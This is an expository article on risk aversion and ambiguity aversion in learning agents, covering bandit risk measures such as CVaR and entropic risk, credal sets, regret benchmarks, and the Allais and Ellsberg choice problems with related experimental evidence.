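# Risk aversion over outcomes and ambiguity aversion over hypotheses in learning agents

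## Two kinds of uncertainty facing a learning agent

A learning agent acts repeatedly in an environment it does not fully know and uses what it observes to make better choices later. Such an agent can be cautious in two ways. Risk aversion is a preference for rewards with less spread, or with a better lower tail, under a probability distribution that the agent takes as given. An ambiguity-averse agent has several candidate distributions, does not combine them into one, and prefers options whose value depends less on which candidate is true. A person who refuses to stake a month's wages on a fair coin is risk averse, while one who would accept that bet but refuses it with a coin of unknown bias is ambiguity averse.

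Theorists disagree about whether ambiguity aversion needs its own theory. On one view, a rational agent always has a single probability distribution, so there is no ambiguity to avoid. Other theorists build caution into how the agent scores a reward distribution, build it into a minimum over candidate environments, or allow both.

### Arms, rounds and rewards

The multi-armed bandit is the simplest setting in which both attitudes appear. On each round, the agent pulls one of several arms and receives a reward. *A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits* (Tan, Prashanth and Jagannathan, 2022) mentions applications to clinical trials, where each arm is a drug, and portfolio choice, where each arm is a portfolio. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) describes the stochastic version, in which each arm has a fixed reward distribution and every pull draws from it independently of the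 past. The agent does not know these distributions at the start and learns about an arm only by pulling it, so it sometimes has to try an arm that looks inferior.

Suppose a bandit arm pays 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Even when p is known, the rewards vary, with variance p(1 − p), and no number of pulls changes that. The agent may also be uncertain about p itself, and pulls reduce this uncertainty a great deal. O'Donoghue (2018) makes the same point with a biased coin in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*. After enough flips, the agent's beliefs about p concentrate around the true value, but the flips remain as random as before.

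### Hypotheses, priors and realizability

A hypothesis is a candidate description of the environment. It assigns each arm a distribution over outcomes (or, more generally, a set of distributions), where an outcome is whatever the agent observes after a pull, including the reward. A Bayesian agent also has a prior, a probability distribution over the hypotheses. It uses Bayes' rule to update the prior to a posterior as data come in, and averages over the hypotheses to get a single predictive distribution for the next reward.

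On a single pull, this averaging makes ignorance of p indistinguishable from ordinary chance. Suppose the agent knows only that p lies between 0.4 and 0.8 and has a uniform prior over that range. The predictive probability of a 1 is 0.6, the same as for an arm whose p is known to be 0.6. Over 100 pulls, the total reward has a mean of 60 in both cases, but its standard deviation is about 4.9 when p is known and about 12.5 when it is unknown, because a low p would lower the chance of a 1 on all 100 pulls.

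A learning problem is realizable if the truth is among the agent's hypotheses. Much of learning theory assumes realizability, but the assumption can fail badly. For example, an agent whose hypotheses are all coins with a fixed bias might see one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. Its estimate of the chance of heads will swing between roughly one third and two thirds forever, and will be highest just as the next long run of tails begins.

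Other agents cause the same problem. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) consider two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in a class may not itself belong to that class. If Alice's strategy is in the class Bob assumes, Bob's may have to be outside the class Alice assumes, and then at least one player faces an opponent that none of their hypotheses describes. Kosoy and Pathak respond by weakening the hypotheses, so that each specifies only part of the environment. Such a hypothesis can be true even when every complete description available to the agent is false.

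### Scoring a given distribution

A risk measure assigns one number to a reward distribution, and here a higher number is better. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, at level α is the average reward in the worst α share of cases. Tan and colleagues define it for losses by an optimisation formula. Rewritten for a reward X, with α as the tail share, the formula is

CVaR_α(X) = max over ξ of { ξ − E[max(ξ − X, 0)] / α }.

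Consider an arm that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, and set α to 0.5. For ξ between 0 and 1, the expression in braces equals ξ − 0.1ξ/0.5, or 0.8ξ. It falls when ξ rises above 1, so the maximum is 0.8, at ξ = 1. Averaging the payoffs over the worst half of cases gives the same number. That half contains all of the zeros (10 per cent of all cases) and enough ones to fill the remaining 40 per cent, so its average is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

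CVaR is often defined in shorthand as the mean reward given that the reward is at or below a quantile, as in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhou, 2025). This is correct for continuous distributions but fails for the arm above. The arm's median reward is 1 and every reward is at or below 1, so the shorthand returns the plain average of 0.9, which reflects no risk aversion.

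The entropic risk of a reward X is −θ log E[exp(−X/θ)], where a smaller θ means more caution. For the same arm, it is about 0.895 at θ = 10, 0.841 at θ = 1 and 0.230 at θ = 0.1. It approaches the mean as θ grows and the worst possible reward as θ shrinks to zero. When θ is large compared with the spread of rewards, it is close to the mean minus the variance divided by 2θ. *Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Entropic Risk Bandits* (2021) uses entropic risk as a bandit learner's objective.

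Entropic risk comes from an exponential utility function. O'Donoghue points out that this is the only utility function for which the value of a sum of independent payoffs equals the sum of their values. This is convenient for an agent that must value a long sequence of rewards step by step. CVaR lacks this property. An arm that gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability has a CVaR of 0 at level 0.5, but the total from two independent pulls has a CVaR of 0.5 at the same level.

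### Sets of distributions

Both formulas need a single probability distribution, which a credal set replaces with many. Kosoy and Pathak define a credal set as a nonempty closed convex set of probability distributions, and each of their hypotheses assigns one such set to each arm. The value of an arm under a hypothesis is the lowest expected reward that any distribution in its set gives. The maximin value is the highest of these values across the arms.

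If an arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8, and 0 otherwise, its expected reward equals that probability, so its minimum expected reward is 0.4. Now suppose a second arm gives 1 exactly when the first would give 0. Its probability of giving 1 is between 0.2 and 0.6, so its minimum is 0.2. The two minimums add up to 0.6, even though the two rewards always add up to 1, because the rule takes each minimum separately and the worst distribution for one arm is the best for the other. Requiring the set of distributions to be closed and convex doesn't change the minimum, since, as Kosoy notes, any set gives the same minimum as its closed convex hull.

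In *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) entered the details of one 70-year-old smoker into five online calculators of heart disease risk and got answers from 25 to 53 per cent. One could take that range as the interval of admissible probabilities. It is less clear whether such an interval expresses only belief. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, observes that an agent might use a narrow interval because it has more information or because it tolerates uncertainty better, and that one cannot tell which from choices made by the worst-case rule. This is a disadvantage compared with the Bayesian approach, which represents an agent's beliefs in the prior and its tastes in the utility function, so that one can inspect them separately.

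The following table compares four arms. Where the chance is unknown, the expected reward and the CVaR use a uniform prior over the interval.

| Arm | Expected reward | CVaR at level 0.5 | Minimum expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 1 with chance 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Pays 0.85 for certain | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Pays 1 with a chance between 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Pays 1 with chance 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

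Between the top two arms, an agent that maximises CVaR takes the certain 0.85. An agent that maximises minimum expected reward (a maximin agent) takes the gamble, because the gamble's distribution is not in doubt and its rule does not penalise spread. Between the bottom two, the CVaR agent takes the arm with the unknown chance and the maximin agent takes the even chance. So neither kind of caution is a stronger version of the other, at least when each agent applies its rule to these inputs.

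### Regret and its benchmark

Learning theorists usually judge an agent by its regret, the shortfall of its rewards from a benchmark that knows the true hypothesis. In a stochastic bandit with N rounds, the expected regret is

N × (expected reward of the best arm) − (expected total reward of the agent).

An agent learns in this sense if its regret grows more slowly than N, so that the average regret per round tends to zero. The formula still depends on which standard we choose for judging the "best arm".

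Suppose only the top two arms of the table are available. An agent that always takes the certain 0.85 loses 0.05 per round in expected reward. It loses nothing in CVaR, whereas an agent that always gambles falls short by 0.05. *Beyond Expected Values* (2026) uses the arm with the best CVaR as the benchmark in its bandit analysis, and the shortfall from that benchmark is CVaR regret. *Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits* (2013) instead measures the gap in mean-variance, a score that weighs an arm's average reward against its variance.

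The phrase "CVaR regret" can also mean different things, depending on which quantity's tail is measured. *Risk-Averse Stochastic Convex Bandit* (2018) distinguishes the risk of the whole sequence of rewards that an algorithm collects from the simpler aim of performing as well as the arm with the best CVaR. *Lower bounds for Bayesian CVaR in interactive problems with local differential privacy* (2026) takes the CVaR of the regret itself under a prior, so the tail consists of the cases where the learner did worst against the ordinary benchmark, and a low reward on one pull has no special weight.

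Credal sets introduce another benchmark for regret. Kosoy and Pathak define maximin regret as N times the maximin value of the true hypothesis, minus the agent's total reward. For the bottom two arms of the table, the maximin value is 0.5. If the unknown chance is in fact 0.7 on every round, an agent that always pulls the even-chance arm has zero maximin regret but an ordinary regret of 0.2 per round. An agent that always pulls the other arm has a maximin regret of minus 0.2 per round. Kosoy concedes that maximin regret is weaker than the usual regret for adversarial bandits, where rewards may follow any pattern and the benchmark is the best fixed arm in hindsight. The weaker benchmark makes guarantees possible in problems where the rewards depend on the arms too irregularly for the standard methods. Regret bounds that use different benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable.

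### Knight's distinction and the epistemic–aleatoric one

The distinction between known and unknown distributions is much older than bandit theory. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) reserved the word "risk" for cases where the distribution of outcomes in a group of instances is known, by calculation or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for cases where it is not, generally because the situation is too unusual to group with others. Later writers often call ambiguity "Knightian uncertainty" and conclude that it affects behaviour, but for an isolated decision Knight saw "no difference for conduct between a measurable risk and an unmeasurable uncertainty", since people turn their opinions into something like odds anyway. The Bayesian view, which Gilboa and Marinacci describe as dominant in economics since the mid-twentieth century, goes further and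 holds that an agent can and should put probabilities on everything.

Machine-learning researchers instead distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which is the randomness of the process, from epistemic uncertainty, which is the agent's ignorance about the process. As *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) explains, uncertainty is usually classed as epistemic if additional information could reduce it and as aleatoric if not. These terms are not equivalent to "risk" and "ambiguity".

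A Bayesian agent can be very uncertain about an arm's chance of reward without having any ambiguity. The agent with the evenly spread prior between 0.4 and 0.8 has epistemic uncertainty, but it still assigns a single probability of 0.6 to the next reward. It can also be cautious about its ignorance without a credal set. Wang and Zhou apply CVaR to the posterior over models, so that the agent values an action by its average performance in the worst share of models. At level 0.5, the arm is then worth 0.5, the average of the chances between 0.4 and 0.6. The resulting pessimism fades in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. O'Donoghue's agent instead responds to the same kind of uncertainty by seeking out actions whose value it does not know, because trying them is informative.

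"Epistemic" does not reliably mean "reducible" either. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) describes a case in which an oracle would know the missing fact and one sample from elsewhere would settle it, but no amount of data from the environment where the system operates would reveal it. The paper therefore separates epistemic uncertainty that more data of the same kind would remove from epistemic uncertainty that only data from a different source would remove. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) recommends dropping both terms and starting from the decision at hand, because the two words have been used for too many concepts.

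Ambiguity can remain however much an agent learns. In one of Kosoy's examples, an agent sets the traffic lights of a small city whose residents drive either to the beach or to the cinema. The expected total number of trips is an unknown constant, which the agent can learn. The split between the two destinations depends on the weather, the films showing and the lights themselves, and Kosoy's hypotheses assign no probability to it, however many days of traffic data the agent collects.

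The interval from 0.4 to 0.8 can be read in two ways. If the arm has one fixed chance somewhere in the interval, the agent has many hypotheses, each with one distribution, and 10,000 pulls will usually locate the chance to within about 0.01. If the chance may move within the interval from round to round, the agent has a single hypothesis with a credal set. Even after 10,000 rounds at 0.7, that hypothesis still allows a chance of 0.4 on the next pull.

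## What the Allais and Ellsberg choices show

Economists studied both kinds of caution through two problems that elicit choices expected utility theory cannot accommodate. In that theory, a person assigns a utility to each outcome, weights it by the outcome's probability and picks the option with the highest total. Maurice Allais's problem, published in *Econometrica* in 1953, uses gambles with known odds. Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 problem uses an urn whose contents the bettor only partly knows. A decision rule can produce either pattern of choices without the other, so the two problems help separate caution about outcomes from caution about hypotheses. However, Allais's problem detects only some forms of risk aversion.

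### Allais's gambles

Suppose someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and four options pay the following prizes in millions of dollars.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The first choice is between A and B, and the second is between C and D. Many people strictly prefer A to B and also D to C, according to Stefánsson and Bradley (2017), in *What Is Risk Aversion?* No utility function allows both preferences. Set the utility of receiving nothing to 0. Someone who prefers A to B must have

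u(1) > 0.89 u(1) + 0.10 u(5), and therefore 0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5).

Someone who prefers D to C must have 0.10 u(5) > 0.11 u(1), which is the exact opposite.

The pattern breaks the independence axiom. For any lotteries X, Y and Z with known odds, the axiom requires that a person who prefers X to Y also prefers "X with probability p, otherwise Z" to "Y with probability p, otherwise Z". In Allais's problem, p is 0.11, X is a certain million, and Y pays 5 million with a chance of 10/11 and nothing otherwise. If Z is a certain million, the two mixtures are A and B. If Z is nothing, they are C and D. Z should therefore not affect the choice, but for many people it does. Stefánsson and Bradley explain that these people value removing a 1 per cent risk of getting nothing more than a 10 per cent chance of 5 million instead of 1 million if removing the risk makes a prize certain, but less if it only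 cuts the risk from 90 to 89 per cent.

### Risk aversion without the Allais pattern

In expected utility theory, a person is risk averse about money whenever their utility function is concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. However risk averse they are, they can still satisfy independence, and if they are risk averse enough to take A, they will also take C. Risk aversion in this sense therefore doesn't explain the Allais pattern, even though A is the safe option.

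Entropic risk ranks options exactly as expected utility does with an exponential utility function, although people often group it with CVaR as a "risk measure" and assume that it departs from expected utility in the same way. The logarithm and the factor θ in its formula only rescale the expected utility, so they leave the order of the options unchanged. With θ at 1 million dollars, A is worth 1 million and B 1.084 million, while C is worth 0.072 million and D 0.105 million, so the agent takes the riskier option both times. With θ at 0.3 million, A is worth 1 million and B 0.953 million, while C is worth 0.034 million and D 0.032 million, so it takes the safer option both times. Both preferences switch at the same value of θ, roughly 0.417 million, so the agent never shows the Allais pattern, even though it is risk averse at every positive θ.

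Some philosophers doubt that a concave utility function describes an attitude to risk at all. Stefánsson and Bradley retell Hansson's story of a professional gambler who refuses to swap his one copy of a favourite book for an even chance of three copies or none. When a decision analyst concludes that he must be risk averse, the gambler replies that he is used to taking risks and that extra copies would be almost worthless to him. Expected utility theory uses the same curve to represent his indifference to spare copies and another person's dislike of gambling. Other theories let an agent respond to the probabilities themselves, so that a given change in the chance of a bad outcome matters more at some probabilities than at others. Allais's problem tests for this kind of response.

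A rule that gives weight 0.2 to the mean and 0.8 to CVaR at level 0.05 responds to probabilities in this way. The worst 5 per cent of cases under B are the 1 per cent that pay nothing and 4 per cent that pay a million, so B's CVaR is 0.04/0.05 = 0.8 million. B's mean is 1.39 million. Under both C and D, the worst 5 per cent of cases all pay nothing.

| Option | Mean | CVaR at level 0.05 | 0.2 × mean + 0.8 × CVaR |
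|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1.39 | 0.8 | 0.918 |
| C | 0.11 | 0 | 0.022 |
| D | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |

The agent therefore chooses A and D, as Allais's subjects tend to. The small risk of getting nothing reduces B's CVaR, but C and D both have the worst possible CVaR, so only their means affect the choice between them.

CVaR alone does not give the strict pattern at any level. Up to level 0.9, D's CVaR is 0 and C's is at least as high. Above 0.9, the agent switches from A to B and from C to D at the same level, 0.9025. So an agent can be risk averse, and even use a risk measure that violates independence in other problems, without making Allais's choices.

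### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg's urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and each of four bets pays $100 or nothing.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | 100 | 100 |

*Between Worlds* (Moscati and Zappia, 2024) recounts Ellsberg's finding that people most often preferred betting on red to betting on black, but preferred betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". The preferred bets have known chances of winning, one third and two thirds. No single probability for black can explain both choices. If a person prefers red because it seems more likely, then P(red) > P(black). If they prefer "black or yellow" for the same reason, then P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow),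 so P(black) > P(red). The shape of the utility function makes no difference, because the only outcomes are $100 and nothing, and everyone prefers $100.

These choices violate the sure-thing principle, one of the postulates from which Leonard Savage derived expected utility with subjective probabilities in 1954. The principle requires that a preference between two options stay the same when a payoff they share changes. The bets on red and on black both pay nothing if the ball is yellow. If that shared payoff is raised to $100, the bets become "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". A person who prefers red in the first pair should therefore prefer "red or yellow" in the second.

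The Allais pattern also violates the sure-thing principle, at least when the gambles use numbered tickets, since A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100. The Ellsberg pattern does not violate independence over known lotteries, because two of its four bets have no known odds. A theory can therefore keep independence wherever the odds are known and still allow Ellsberg's choices.

Ellsberg accepted that careless violations would be weak evidence about how people ought to choose, so he looked for people who understood the postulates and violated them anyway. Between 1959 and 1960 he put the problem to seminar audiences that included many leading decision theorists. Moscati and Zappia report that Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu followed the postulates, while Howard Raiffa tended to violate them, felt guilty and corrected his choices. Jacob Marschak, Norman Dalkey and Savage himself violated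 the postulates and stood by their choices. Defenders of a single prior still regard such choices as mistakes.

Most later experiments with the original urn found the same majority pattern, but the strength of the effect depends on the design. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve replaced the urn with decks of red, black and white cards and varied the share of red cards. They estimated the share at which each subject was indifferent between "red" and "black", and the share at which the subject was indifferent between "black or white" and "red or white". Under the sure-thing principle, the two shares must be equal. A person who treats black and white as equally likely is indifferent at one third in both comparisons. A person who assumes the worst about the unknown cards is indifferent at 0 in the first and at one half in the second. The equal-likelihood theory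 fitted the choices substantially better than its rivals, and ambiguity aversion was only a secondary effect, weaker than the researchers had expected.

### How a rule can give one pattern and not the other

A rule is law-invariant if its value depends only on the probability distribution of rewards, not on which events produce them. The rule that mixes the mean with CVaR is law-invariant, since it is computed from only the prizes and their probabilities. Suppose an agent applies this rule to Ellsberg's urn using any single prior. Each bet is then a chance of winning $100, and its score rises with that chance. If the agent strictly prefers red to black, it must give black a chance below one third. "Red or yellow" then has a chance above two thirds, so the agent prefers it to "black or yellow". Hence no single prior gives the strict Ellsberg pattern, although the same rule gives the Allais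 pattern.

Besides law-invariance, the argument requires a score that never falls when the chance of the prize rises. Some mean-variance scores fail this condition. Suppose the prize is 1, the score is the mean minus seven times the variance, and the agent thinks black has a chance of one half. Then "red" scores −1.22 against −1.25 for "black", and "black or yellow" scores −0.89 against −1.25 for "red or yellow", which is the full Ellsberg pattern. But this agent would also rather have nothing, which scores 0, than hold any of the four bets for free, so the exception matters little for agents that anyone would want to build.

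Maximin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler axiomatized in 1989, does the reverse. Suppose the credal set allows any probability of black between 0 and two thirds, and rewards are in dollars. The lowest expected reward is 33.3 for "red" and 0 for "black", since the urn may hold no black balls. It is 66.7 for "black or yellow" but only 33.3 for "red or yellow", since the urn may hold no yellow balls. The agent therefore makes Ellsberg's choices. Maximin expected utility is not law-invariant, because "red" and "black" have the same reward distribution under a prior that gives black a probability of one third, yet the agent values them at 33.3 and 0.

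In Allais's problem, the agent knows the chance of every ticket. If it accepts the stated odds, each option has only one possible distribution, so its minimum expected utility is its ordinary expected utility. The agent then satisfies independence and cannot make Allais's choices, whatever its utility function. An agent that suspected a rigged draw would have a larger credal set and might choose differently. *Ellsberg Revisited* (Halevy, 2007) notes that Gilboa and Schmeidler's framework assumes expected utility for known lotteries, while derivations of the maximin rule that use only subjective uncertainty make no prediction about how the agent values lotteries with several stages.

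An agent can also show both patterns, for example by computing the mixture of mean and CVaR under every distribution in the credal set and taking the lowest result. The table gives the choices of five agents. Those with a single prior treat black and yellow as equally likely.

| Rule | A or B | C or D | "Red" or "black" | "Black or yellow" or "red or yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | B | D | Indifferent | Indifferent |
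| Entropic risk, θ = 0.3 million | A | C | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| 0.2 × mean + 0.8 × CVaR | A | D | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| Maximin expected reward | B | D | Red | Black or yellow |
| Lowest 0.2 × mean + 0.8 × CVaR over the credal set | A | D | Red | Black or yellow |

### Do the two patterns go together in people?

The two patterns could still have a common cause in human psychology, and the economist Uzi Segal proposed one in 1987. In his account, people may see an unknown urn as a compound lottery, a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries. The first stage determines the urn's contents, and the second determines which ball is drawn. Multiplying the probabilities through the stages, which economists call reducing the lottery, gives one overall chance of winning. Segal considered people who do not reduce the lottery and who distort the probabilities at each stage.

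Suppose a person squares probabilities, so that a known even chance of a prize worth 1 has a value of 0.25. An urn holds ten balls, and every number of winning balls from 0 to 10 is equally likely, so the overall chance of winning is again one half. The person first values the bet for each possible composition, then values the lottery over those results by weighting each increase in value by the squared chance of reaching at least that value. The bet is then worth about 0.168, so the person prefers the known even chance despite having a definite prior over the urn's contents. The argument from law-invariance does not apply, since the person values two bets with the same overall chance differently. The same squaring can also produce the Allais pattern. If 5 million is worth twice as much to the person as 1 million, and 1 million is worth 1, the person prefers A (worth 1) to B (0.990), and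 D (0.020) to C (0.012).

Halevy tested for such a link by asking subjects to bet on the colour of a ball from each of four urns with ten balls:

- Urn 1 held five red and five black balls.
- Urn 2 held red and black balls in unknown proportion.
- Urn 3 held a number of red balls that a random ticket set between 0 and 10.
- Urn 4 held ten red balls or ten black balls, with equal chances.

Subjects stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. If a random offer was higher, they received that amount, and otherwise they played the bet. In the main experiment, 104 students played for $2 Canadian per urn, and in a second experiment, 38 more played for $20. Halevy counted subjects as ambiguity neutral if they gave the same price for urns 1 and 2, and as reducing compound lotteries if they gave the same price for urns 1, 3 and 4.

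Ambiguity neutrality was almost perfectly associated with reducing compound lotteries. Of the 23 subjects who reduced them, 22 were ambiguity neutral, and of the 114 who were not ambiguity neutral, 113 failed to reduce them. These results fit poorly with maximin expected utility as a description of people, at least in the version with known lotteries. An ambiguity-averse maximin subject should give one price for urns 1, 3 and 4 and a lower one for urn 2, but at most one of the 142 subjects did so. Segal's model fits only about half of the subjects who failed to reduce compound lotteries, and the rest valued urn 1 the most and urn 4 the least.

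Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido (2015), in *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity*, found a weaker link between ambiguity aversion and failure to reduce compound lotteries than Halevy did. Their 115 subjects, 75 of them students at an elite French engineering school, bet on two-ball urns for a €50 prize. Of the 30 ambiguity-neutral subjects, 17 failed to reduce compound lotteries, compared with 6 of 28 in Halevy's data. Of the 17 subjects who did reduce them, 4 were ambiguity averse. All four were engineering students, which suggests that some people avoid ambiguity even though they can do the arithmetic. But four is a small number, and the difference from Halevy's 1 in 23 is only marginally significant.

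Correlations of this kind also have a measurement problem. Both of Halevy's classifications use the price for urn 1, so a subject who misprices that urn will seem both to care about ambiguity and to mishandle compound lotteries. Dean and Ortoleva (2015), in *Is it All Connected?*, warn about this and use a measure of compound attitudes that leaves out the known urn. They still find a strong link with ambiguity aversion.

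An experiment that changes people's ability to reduce compound lotteries gives better evidence about causes. Wu, Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *On the Psychological Foundations of Ambiguity and Compound Risk Aversion*, taught one group to reduce compound lotteries and taught a control group the basics of a foreign language. In the control group, aversion to compound lotteries and aversion to unknown urns correlated at 0.64 or 0.71, depending on the type of compound lottery, which is about as high as the correlation between two measurements of the same attitude. Aversion to compound lotteries almost vanished in the group taught to reduce them, but ambiguity aversion stayed about as strong as in the control group. It should have weakened too if it came from an inability to reduce. The correlation between the two attitudes became low and insignificant. The same was true of ambiguity about the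 prices of foreign securities, which subjects are less likely to picture as an urn of unknown composition.

Wu and colleagues conclude that people who cannot work out the overall odds of a compound lottery treat it as ambiguous and avoid it for that reason. This reverses the usual explanation, and would explain Halevy's correlation without making ambiguity aversion a by-product of poor arithmetic. It also fits *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016), in which students and policy makers mostly reduced compound lotteries when the objective probabilities were simple enough. Their attitudes to ambiguity were much more closely associated with their attitudes to two-stage uncertainty when one stage was subjective.

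These experiments concern compound lotteries, so they are only indirect evidence about Allais's choices. Dean and Ortoleva measured both patterns in the same 190 students at Brown University. To measure the Allais effect, they replaced the sure million with $4 or $8 and found the prize that made each subject indifferent between the first two options. They compared it with the prize that made the subject indifferent between the second two. The two prizes are equal if the subject maximizes expected utility. They measured ambiguity aversion by comparing the values subjects gave to bets on a bag of 20 red and 20 black chips and on a bag of unknown composition.

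The two patterns occurred together more often than chance would predict. Of the ambiguity-averse subjects, 54 per cent showed the Allais effect in the usual direction, compared with 33 per cent of those who were ambiguity neutral. But among subjects in general, a stronger Allais effect did not go with stronger ambiguity aversion. When Dean and Ortoleva looked for groups of measures that vary together, attitudes to unknown and compound bags fell into one group and the two Allais-type measures into another. Attitudes to the unknown bag were almost unrelated to the Allais group. Ordinary risk aversion, measured with even-chance lotteries, mostly went with the ambiguity group but was also related to the Allais measures.

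Segal's model predicts a link between the sizes of the two effects, so the absence of that link is evidence against a single cause. But the estimates are imprecise, and the stakes may have been too low to bring out Allais's pattern. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, examined 83 experiments from 30 studies and called the pattern "fragile", most likely to appear when the payoffs are large and hypothetical. Some of the students who showed only ambiguity aversion when playing for a few dollars might also have made Allais's choices for prizes in the millions.

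## The case for a single prior

One can accept that many people make Ellsberg's choices and still think that a rational agent would not. On the Bayesian view, an agent should put a prior on its hypotheses, average them into one predictive distribution and choose the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose hypothesis h has prior weight π(h) and gives outcome o the probability P_h(o | a) when the agent takes action a. The predictive probability of o is then

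P(o | a) = Σ_h π(h) P_h(o | a),

and the value of the action is Σ_o P(o | a) u(o). Averaging the expected utilities of the separate hypotheses with the same weights gives the same number, since this only changes the order of the additions. The value of an action therefore depends on the average of the hypotheses and not on how much they disagree.

### Caution in the utility function

A Bayesian agent can still avoid an arm because it knows little about that arm. Suppose it must commit for 100 pulls to one of the two arms compared earlier, one with a known chance of 0.6 and the other with a uniform prior between 0.4 and 0.8. The unknown arm's total has the same mean but a larger spread. If the agent values the total by entropic risk with θ at 100, equivalent to an exponential utility function, the known arm is worth about 59.9 and the unknown arm about 59.2. The agent prefers the known arm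 out of ordinary risk aversion, though it would be indifferent for a single pull.

Soares (2014), in the forum series *Knightian uncertainty*, argues that all caution belongs in the utility function. Soares would refuse a bet on a thousand-sided die that loses $898 on one face, even if its average winnings were slightly better than those of a safe alternative. Soares would accept the bet if the same numbers were units of utility, because those units already include how bad the loss would be.

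The worst-case (maximin) rule does not reliably avoid ruinous bets either. In Soares's Game of Drawers, an agent faces one of two boxes, without knowing which, and must open drawer A or drawer B. Drawer B pays $2 in the worse box and $10 in the better one. Drawer A has a 99 per cent chance of losing $1,000, but its rare prize is large enough (over $99,200) to give it the higher expected value in the worse box. A maximin agent considers only that box, so it opens drawer A. This is a good objection to recommending maximin as a general form of prudence, but a weaker one to ambiguity aversion, because a maximin agent with a sufficiently concave utility function would open drawer B.

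Soares also describes a Bayesian, Paranoid Perry, who acts like a maximin agent. Perry believes that nature sets the unknown odds after seeing which bet Perry has picked, and always sets them unfavourably. This belief is reasonable when a bookmaker may have rigged the bet, and a Bayesian with a less extreme prior would abandon it given contrary evidence. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, similarly argue that people make Ellsberg's choices because they have learned to distrust odds that an opponent could manipulate, and misapply this habit to an experimenter's urn.

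### When news reverses a plan

A natural defence of the sure-thing principle appeals to what an agent may later learn. If an agent would prefer to bet on red after learning that the ball is not yellow, and would be indifferent between the bets after learning that it is yellow, it should prefer to bet on red before learning anything. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that an agent that violates the principle faces problems as soon as it receives information. Their examples can be adapted to Ellsberg's urn.

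Suppose a maximin agent gets $100 if the ball is yellow. If it is not, the agent is told so and then bets on red or black, again for $100. The agent's credal set allows any probability of black between 0 and two thirds. After learning that the ball is not yellow, the agent applies Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set separately. A prior probability b of black becomes b/(b + 1/3), which lies between 0 and two thirds, so the probability of red lies between one third and 1.

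| Plan if the ball is not yellow | Minimum before the news | Minimum after hearing "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Bet on black | 66.7 | 0 |

The agent plans to bet on black and then bets on red.

If the agent does not foresee the switch, it can lose money for certain. Given a choice between "red or yellow" for free and the arrangement above for $1, it pays the dollar because it expects to end up with "black or yellow". If the ball is not yellow, the agent switches to red. Whatever the ball's colour, the agent ends up with $1 less than if it had taken the free bet.

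An agent that foresees the switch avoids this loss, but it would rather not hear the news. It values the bet on "black or yellow" at $66.67 if it can commit now and at only $33.33 if it hears the news first, so it would pay up to $33.33 not to hear it. A Bayesian expected-utility maximizer would never pay to avoid information in this situation, because it could ignore what it heard. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reject the comparison with a smoker who throws away cigarettes to avoid temptation, because a craving is a physical fact that the smoker has to plan around, whereas a set of priors is the agent's own way of thinking about uncertainty, which it can change. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that the agent is trading the value of information, which is positive even under ambiguity, against the value of commitment. This explains the behaviour, but a critic can still ask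 why the agent needs protection from its own later choices.

The agent could also stick to its plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein discuss a proposal by Hanany and Klibanoff, in which the agent discards any distributions that would overturn the plan after the news. Here, that means those that give black a probability below one sixth. The updated probability of black then lies between one third and two thirds, and the agent no longer prefers red. But an agent that never stood to win $100 on yellow would have planned to bet on red, so it would discard nothing, and its updated probability of black would range from 0 to two thirds. The two agents would therefore hold different beliefs despite starting with the same credal set and hearing the same news.

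This makes the agent sensitive to sunk costs. Suppose it can pay in advance for a $100 prize that it receives if the ball is yellow. If the price is $30, it buys the prize and later bets on black, but if the price is $40, it declines and later bets on red. By the time it bets, it knows that the ball is not yellow, so the prize is irrelevant. Al-Najjar and Weinstein conclude that such "beliefs" are not really beliefs, because beliefs should change only in response to facts.

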